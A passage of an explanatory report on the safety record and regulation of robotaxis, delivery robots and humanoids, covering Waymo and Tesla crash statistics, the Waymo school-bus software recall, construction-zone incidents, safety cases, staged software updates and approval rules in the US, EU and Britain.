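Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. The law requires it to report any crash that deploys an airbag or allegedly injures someone, and police reports, insurance claims and injured people could expose missing cases. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check. But Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million.

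Insurance claims provide another check, because people outside the company make them. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving newer cars.

Companies also write the descriptions that researchers read. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the descriptions from all companies that file reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified seven of these the same way from the company's text alone. Jang therefore used the points of contact to determine who hit whom.

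In the more serious rear-end crashes studied, automated cars without a driver on board struck the car ahead about once for every eight times another car struck them (a ratio of 0.12). Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one car behind and one in front. The difference suggests that these automated cars rarely cause rear-end crashes, unless they brake in ways that lead people to hit them.

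Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined individual reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a sign or signal. Where a Waymo's behaviour may have contributed to the crash, the usual problem was excessive caution.

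When a robot car stops out of caution, it can lead to injuries that crash statistics leave out. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres). Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The published account mentions no contact with the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes involving contact with its vehicle. Human crash data have the same gap, but it matters more for robots if they stop in traffic more often than people do.

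### Empty cars and rare deaths

Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger, with no one inside who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 19% of crashes involving empty Waymos caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% of crashes involving occupied ones.

Jang estimated how much empty cars contribute to the difference in crash severity across all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 66% of comparable human crashes and 28% of driverless ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, which leaves a gap of 22 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the original gap. This estimate concerns how bad a crash is once it happens, so it does not mean that empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's lower injury rate.

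Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the result. Empty cars also prevent some injuries, since they have no occupants to hurt, although extra trips without passengers add traffic.

Deaths are still too rare to conclude firmly whether automated vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 50 million miles would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

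Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation applies only if nobody has died. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has too few miles to test for a difference. It includes deaths in its count of three serious crashes, so at most three crashes should have been fatal. However, the company lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so the count may rise.

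### What Tesla's numbers measure

Tesla's robotaxi record is smaller and mixes three kinds of driving. Until January 2026, all the robotaxis had a safety monitor on board. Some now run without one, and staff can steer them remotely.

By January, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles and calculated one crash every 57,000 miles, a far worse rate than that of human drivers. But companies report minor contacts that human drivers would never report. In 41% of Waymo's reported vehicle crashes, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Tesla's safety monitors may also have prevented other crashes, which would make the cars look safer than they would be unsupervised.

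In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blog critical of Tesla, counted 43 crashes of the company's robotaxis in the federal files up to September. A monitor was on board in 19 of them. The other 24 involved driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles, so they crashed about 12 times per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had about 7.4 reported crashes of any severity per million miles in the IIHS data, which come from a period when companies also had to report more trivial contacts. This suggests that Tesla's cars have minor crashes more often. But the cities and years differ, and Teoh and colleagues removed incidents in places such as car parks from the Waymo count, while the blog may have kept them.

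The blog mentions one driverless crash with an injury, which sent someone to hospital. One such crash in 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 falls within that range, so the injuries do not show which company's cars are safer.

In July, a Tesla executive claimed that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The blog's count includes about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. Even if there were no notable incidents, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one every 127,000 miles.

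Tesla used to have the regulator redact its crash descriptions. Unredacted versions later showed that remote workers had been driving in at least two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One robotaxi mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Motorhead now counts five such crashes and says Tesla reported the automated system as engaged in all of them. Anyone using only the standard fields of the reports would blame the software for a human's steering.

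Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four happened during driverless taxi service, all at about 5 mph or less. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board.

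Tesla also publishes a safety report on privately owned cars using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Tesla claimed about 5 million miles per major collision in North America. Owners have to supervise the software and prevent its mistakes, so this figure measures the software and the human together. If the software would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles and owners prevented 99% of them, the figure would be the same.

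Tesla considers the comparison between supervised and manual driving in its own cars the most direct, because the same equipment records both. This removes differences between makes of car, but owners decide when to switch the software on, and they may drive manually in the rain or on confusing streets. Tesla's comparison with the national average needs a further assumption, because government data do not separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, and the company estimates the split from its own manually driven cars.

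Deaths in Tesla cars are hard for outsiders to investigate. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used redacted federal records to find three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reported as engaged. A report that the system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash, or what the driver was doing.

### Delivery robots and humanoids

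Nobody can make even these imperfect comparisons for delivery robots, because there is no common count of the miles they drive. Robots have crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, and people in Jersey City and in Tempe, Arizona, have claimed that delivery robots injured them. Together with the Tallinn collision, these cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Claims of injury also can't be counted as confirmed injuries.

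A count of miles would help, but it would still take time to estimate the injury rate precisely. Suppose that 2,000 robots each drive ten miles a day, or 7.3 million miles a year in total, and that they injure two people in that year. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could be from 0.03 to about one injury per million miles. With 20 injuries the interval would be much narrower, but the estimate would be too low if some injuries went unrecorded. For example, a robot's sensors may detect a collision but miss a pedestrian who falls while stepping out of its way.

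It is also unclear what to compare the robots with. Robots that replace couriers in cars could injure people on the pavement and still reduce injuries overall, whereas almost any injury caused by robots that replace couriers on foot is an extra one. A citywide total would not show that risk had moved from the road to the pavement, where wheelchair users and old people have less chance of avoiding it.

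Hours near people would be a better measure of exposure for humanoids than miles, because a robot can kick someone while standing in place. The incidents in which two children were kicked at shows in China became news because someone filmed or reported them. Nobody has published how many hours such robots perform, how close the audience stands or how many minor injuries staff deal with on the spot.

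A manufacturer could collect this information quickly. If 10,000 home robots each worked near people for two hours a day, they would accumulate 3 million hours in 150 days. If nobody was hurt in that time, the rule of three would put the injury rate below one per million hours. The company would need a reliable way to learn about injuries, since a family might not report a bruised child.

### How a large fleet turns rare faults into regular events

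Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI examined, or about 3.3 million a week. Its fleet has grown since, so 4 million a week is a reasonable assumption for the calculations here. A fault that appears once in 10 million miles then appears on average every

10 million / 4 million = 2.5 weeks

If a fault occurs on average once every 10 million miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take a thousand years to cover that distance. A hundred test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take 500 days and still have a 37% chance of not encountering the fault. If Waymo reaches its reported target of 20,000 cars and each drives as far per day as its cars do now, the same fault will appear on average every three and a half days.

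The number of injuries also grows with the fleet, even if the cars do not become more dangerous. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, driving 4 million miles a week leads to between two and three a week. A fleet five times as large would have about 13. Human drivers would have about 75 over the same distance, by Waymo's benchmark, but their crashes would involve thousands of unrelated drivers and few would make the news.

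Shared software makes a robot fleet's failures less independent than those of human drivers. If a software version misreads a certain road layout, every car running that version may make the same mistake, whereas a person's habit of misreading it affects only the places where that person drives. Waymo issued a recall over one such shared fault, which involved stopped school buses. The company can also correct every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

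Each correction changes the system, so the crash record covers many different versions. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. About four fifths of its miles date from after 2024, so the total mostly reflects recent versions, but it is weaker evidence about the latest one. At 4 million miles a week, it would take three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that a new version is better than the human benchmark. Showing that it is at least as safe as Waymo's own record would take 271 million miles without one, or about 16 months, and the company would probably have replaced it by then.

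## Approving, updating and recalling a fleet

A company can't wait 16 months for crash statistics before releasing each new version of its software, so it has to rely on other evidence. It can organise that evidence in a safety case.

### Claim, argument and evidence

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The organisation publishes UL 4600, a voluntary standard for vehicles and other machines that work without human supervision. Older car standards cover hardware and software failures and functions that fall short of their purpose. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes these standards as insufficient for highly automated cars.

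UL 4600 sets goals and lets the developer choose how to meet them. For example, according to UL Standards & Engagement, a developer could argue that its vehicle avoids pedestrians by steering around those it detects and stopping when it can't.

Suppose a developer claims that its delivery robot overlooks an approaching car in only one crossing in a million, because the camera and the radar each miss one car in 1,000 and 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. Even if both measurements are right, multiplying them is valid only if the sensors miss cars independently. If one crossing in 1,000 takes place in heavy sleet, and both sensors miss the car in a tenth of those, sleet alone causes one miss in 10,000 crossings, a hundred times the claimed rate. The developer would have to keep the robot indoors in heavy sleet or add a sensor that works in it.

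UL explains that assessors mainly check whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed, and that developers must keep records such as a log of known hazards. The standard does not set a crash rate that vehicles must meet, so two companies can follow it and accept different risks. A developer who writes the safety case after deciding to launch will tend to look for supporting evidence, which is a good reason to have someone outside the project try to refute the case.

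### Small first deployments

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviewed whether its software was ready before a deployment, then monitored whether the cars met the targets used to approve it. A small first deployment limits the harm if the cars miss those targets.

Suppose a company starts with 50 cars that each drive 150 miles a day. If they are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, with 40 injury crashes per million miles, the first injury crash will happen after about three days on average, and the company can then take the cars off the road. A fleet of 4,000 equally dangerous cars would have about 24 injury crashes a day. To show that they do better than people, the 50 cars would need to drive 750,000 miles without an injury crash, which would take 100 days.

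The result applies only to the kinds of roads, weather and hours in which the cars drove. A company that wants to add freeways or snow therefore needs new evidence, and it should decide how much is enough before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a target the fleet has already met.

### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

Many of a learned policy's behaviours depend on the same parameters, so retraining a car to wait longer for cyclists may also change how it behaves at roundabouts.

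*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a better average benchmark score is not enough to justify releasing an update. Suppose the old version of a robot's software fails 100 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new version fails 80. The new version may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40 new ones. If most of the 40 involve wheelchair users, releasing the update would make the street more dangerous for them. The paper also warns that a safety claim can stop being valid without any obvious failure, for example after a change of sensor, payload or cloud service.

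Engineers can start by working out which parts of the safety case an update affects. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes this step, called change impact analysis, in a process it applies to Wayve's end-to-end driving system. The analysis is easy if the update changes only the door-lock software, but much harder if it changes a network that does most of the driving, because almost any claim about the car may depend on that network.

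Evidence from the road can also invalidate a safety case even if nobody has changed the software. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes monitoring indicators that show when the safety case needs revision. For a robotaxi, one indicator could be the share of stopped school buses that the car drives past.

### From regression tests to the whole fleet

A regression test checks that something which worked before an update still works afterwards. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) shows how quickly such tests add up. It considers two updates to a car's adaptive cruise control and three to its lane-keeping assistance. Including the originals, there are three versions of one component and four of the other, which gives 11 combinations besides the original pair. The full suite of 224 tests takes 59 hours of simulated time, so testing all 11 would take 649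 hours, or 27 days. The paper looks for ways to order the tests so that those most likely to reveal a failure run first. Developers can also run tests in parallel, but the tests still cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test.

A silent trial, often called shadow mode, can find other problems. The new software runs in cars on the road and receives live sensor readings, but the old software keeps control. Engineers examine the moments when the two disagree. If that happens once every 1,000 miles in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, they have 4,000 cases a week to sort. Like replay, a silent trial cannot test how the new software handles the results of its own decisions, because the car never acts on them.

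In a staged release, the company first installs the new software on a few cars. Suppose the update has a fault that appears once every 500,000 miles. If 1% of the fleet runs the update for a week, those cars drive 40,000 miles and have an 8% chance of encountering the fault. With 10% of the fleet, the chance rises to 55%, and with the whole fleet, the fault would appear about eight times a week. The early stages of a release therefore reveal frequent faults but miss most rare ones.

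If a fault appears, the company can roll back the cars to the previous version. This is faster than writing a fix and relies on software that has already been on the road. But rolling back restores every fault that the update repaired, and the previous version may not work with newer maps or sensors. The company can instead keep the new version and withdraw the cars from the places where it fails.

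### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver on board approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta as students were getting off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to the students, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

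Many more cases emerged in Austin, where all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had documented 19 cases by early December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, citing the district's letter, reports that in one case a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

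| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo begins releasing the software that it later recalls |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
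| December to March 2026 | Austin records further violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

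The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so testing it alone might have found nothing wrong. The conflict between two goals resembles the badly weighted reward terms described earlier, but Waymo did not disclose whether the feature or the new prediction method was learned. Philip Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he would expect an end-to-end learning system to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, but he does not claim that this was the cause.

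The fault may have been harder to find because few school buses run in summer, so cars testing a new version in July would have met hardly any. Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a fix and another 18 to install it everywhere. A rollback might have been quicker, but the filing does not mention one.

The fault also probably does not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November. But Austin's videos start with the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026), before most cars had the new software. Atlanta's count goes back to May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

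No car had to go to a garage for the recall, because Waymo had finished installing the fix on 17 November. Software recalls often work this way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns Waymo software that the company had started replacing six months before filing the report. Such a recall is still useful because the company has to describe the defect publicly and the regulator can check whether the remedy worked.

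### Violations after the fix

In a memo of 20 November, the Austin school district counted five violations since Waymo had told it about the update on 5 November. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because the installation took until 17 November. The old software cannot explain the later violations that FOX 7 Austin lists, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall, but she did not order either. The company announced the recall but refused to suspend service, saying it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school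 bus passing* (2025).

In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district car park and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A test with parked buses can show whether the cars recognise different patterns of lights, but not how they behave when other drivers are passing the bus.

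NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

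The car had stopped correctly and sent the agent the right query, so the fix for the priority-vehicle fault could not have prevented this violation. One remedy would be to keep the car waiting while its own sensors detect flashing lights, whatever the agent answers. This would delay the car when the software mistakes another vehicle for a school bus. The NTSB does not explain why the agent answered "No" and has not yet determined a probable cause. It has since added a 25 March violation to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

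Waymo told CBS News that it was confident its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers do (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. By mid-January, Waymo had received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations that Austin's school district had issued that school year, or about 0.34%. If Waymo's cars accounted for less than 0.34% of all encounters with stopped buses, they did worse than the average driver, but nobody has published that share.

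The district also points out that about 98% of the drivers it cited did not receive a second citation. This is a fair criticism of how slowly Waymo corrected the behaviour, but a poor way to compare how often it occurred, because Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week at the time, about as far as 200 ordinary drivers travel in a year.

### The query of November 2026

NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency announced the query three days later and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential.

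The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. If, for example, there were ten incidents in the two months before the fix and 12 in the six months after, 55% came afterwards, although the monthly rate fell from five to two. The fleet was also growing, and more people were looking out for violations after the recall, both of which could have raised the later count. But the later incidents show that the fix was incomplete, whether the remaining cause was software, remote staff or both.

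According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus that has no camera without being cited. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of recall procedures for software that companies can update over time.

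### Construction zones and a state permit

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones followed a similar course, but in this case the authorities could act faster. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between traffic cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall.

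In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company began resuming freeway service on 25 June, four days before the last car received the new software.

On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the DMV will consider lifting the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions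 or injuries. According to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the company also stopped offering freeway rides in other states but continues to test there with people behind the wheel.

The California DMV could ban Waymo from freeways within six days because Waymo needs the agency's permit. Potter (2026) explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a restriction to that permit. The Austin school district could not do the same because it had no permit to restrict.

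### Who has to approve what

The rules depend on the type of robot and the place. The table shows the main ones as of late 2026.

| Place | Robots | Who decides before they go into service |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal rules | Cars | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |
| California | Driverless taxis | The DMV approves the vehicles' operation and area, and the Public Utilities Commission approves passenger service |
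| EU and other places that apply UN rules | Cars | A national authority approves each type of vehicle |
| Great Britain | Self-driving vehicles | The government authorises vehicles and licenses operators under a 2024 Act that is not yet fully in force |
| EU | Delivery robots, humanoids and other machines | Usually the manufacturer, but from January 2027 an independent body for some learned safety functions |
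| US states and cities | Delivery robots | State law, sometimes with a city permit |

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, does not approve new vehicles or technologies in advance, it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests whether driving software stops the vehicle for a school bus.

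The agency therefore relies heavily on crash reports. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Crash reports don't cover incidents without a collision, such as when a car passes a school bus without hitting anything. They also lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, which IIHS criticised.

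### The Cybercab audit

Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data and process behind Tesla's claim that the car meets all applicable federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

The word "applicable" matters because some federal standards assume a human driver. If a rule requiring mirrors applies to the Cybercab, Tesla needs an exemption to leave them out; otherwise, it can certify the car without asking anyone. Exemptions have long been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to conclude that a rule does not apply. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla's certification depended on such conclusions. Its audit has not found a violation and does not directly assess how well the car drives.

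### UN, EU and British rules for cars

UN Regulation 157 was the first international rule for approving an automated driving function. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and at first covered only lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. Later amendments added lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles.

The EU and UN rules both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). Only the EU rule ties the acceptable level of risk to the vehicle's operational design domain. This can matter because a car that is as safe as an average driver on all roads may still be less safe than human drivers on the particular streets where it operates.

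UN Regulation 156, which took effect on the same day as Regulation 157, covers software updates. The manufacturer must show an authority that it has a sound process for managing updates, including records of which software each vehicle runs. An update that affects something the authority approved may need a new approval, while others can go ahead under the approved process. A UN working group has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case. Under its timetable, the regulation would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest.

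Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets. An authorised company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In June 2025 the government scheduled pilots of commercial driverless services to start in spring 2026 and the full system to start in the second half of 2027.

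### Machines that learn their safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to delivery robots and humanoids but not to ordinary cars. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body has to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

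A humanoid's learned walking policy does not automatically count as a safety function. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes close, the scanner performs the safety function. If a neural network detects the person and triggers the stop, the rule on "self-evolving" behaviour may apply, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that is frozen after training. "Self-evolving" could mean learning in use, which would exclude most of the robots described so far, or it could include any network whose behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer. Under the narrower reading, manufacturers would assess frozen networks themselves, even though these can also fail in unfamiliar situations.

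The regulation also requires control systems to keep self-evolving machines within their defined task and area of movement. Manufacturers must be able to correct such a machine at any time, and software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions.

### Delivery robots, service robots and humanoids

Rules for delivery robots vary widely within the United States. In 2017 San Francisco limited test robots to 3 mph and required a person within 30 feet (9 metres). Pennsylvania's law of 2020 allows robots weighing up to 550 lb (250 kg) without cargo to travel at 12 mph in pedestrian areas. At those limits, a robot has about 3.6 kJ of kinetic energy, nearly 30 times as much as the 50 kg robot travelling at 5 mph in the first section. A state law can also prevent cities from setting stricter limits. A city that issues permits can cap the number of robots, keep them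 off narrow pavements and require reports of injuries, which would supply some of the missing data on how often people get hurt.

The main international standard for robots that help people at home or in public buildings is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal-care robots. It came out long before companies sold humanoids for the home. The contact and separation limits described earlier come from standards for industrial robots.

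ISO 25785-1, a standard for legged industrial robots, is meant to fill part of the gap. As Sharif noted, ISO was still drafting it in 2026, so no manufacturer can yet claim to comply with a finished version. It will not cover a humanoid in a living room or at a martial arts show, which will need separate rules. ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires them.

### Approval first, or recall later?

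The school-bus case is a good argument for requiring approval before deployment. NHTSA had no test that the August release had to pass, and a basic one with a stopped bus might have exposed the fault before children encountered it. Koopman proposes adding such tests to the federal standards to cover school buses, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He concedes that a road test can't prove a car is safe. But it would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and make it easier to order a recall when a car later fails at something it did correctly in the test.

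An authority that approves a fleet can also withdraw its approval. Koopman notes that Waymo faced no apparent consequences from state regulators for its school-bus violations, whereas a human driver with dozens of them would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system that would force a fleet to stop, or to avoid certain places, after repeated violations. Such a system would have to adjust for mileage, or the largest fleet would lose its permit first, even if its cars were the safest.

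Supporters of self-certification can point out that approving a car in early 2025 would not have prevented a fault that arrived with an update in August. To prevent it, an authority would have had to approve every update, which also delays fixes. Waymo began installing its fix six days after deciding on it. If a regulator had needed two months to approve the fix, the faulty software would have stayed on the road until January, unless the cars stopped driving.

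Delay can also cause injuries. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 12 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 4 million miles, which its fleet drives in roughly a week. Keeping a fleet of that size off the road for six months would lead to about 320 more injury crashes if people drove the same miles instead. This is a strong argument against delaying a company that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, but it doesn't apply to a newcomer, whose cars may be worse than human drivers and whose early crashes would be the evidence that prompted a recall.

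Regulators would probably do better to require approval for a first deployment and for each major expansion, and to let companies release routine updates under a process that the regulators audit. UN Regulation 156 already treats many updates this way. Regulators would also need the power to restrict a fleet within days, as California did on its freeways. In Austin, a regulator with that power could have kept Waymo's cars away from school buses for a few hours a day while the company worked on the fix, and let the rest of the service keep running.
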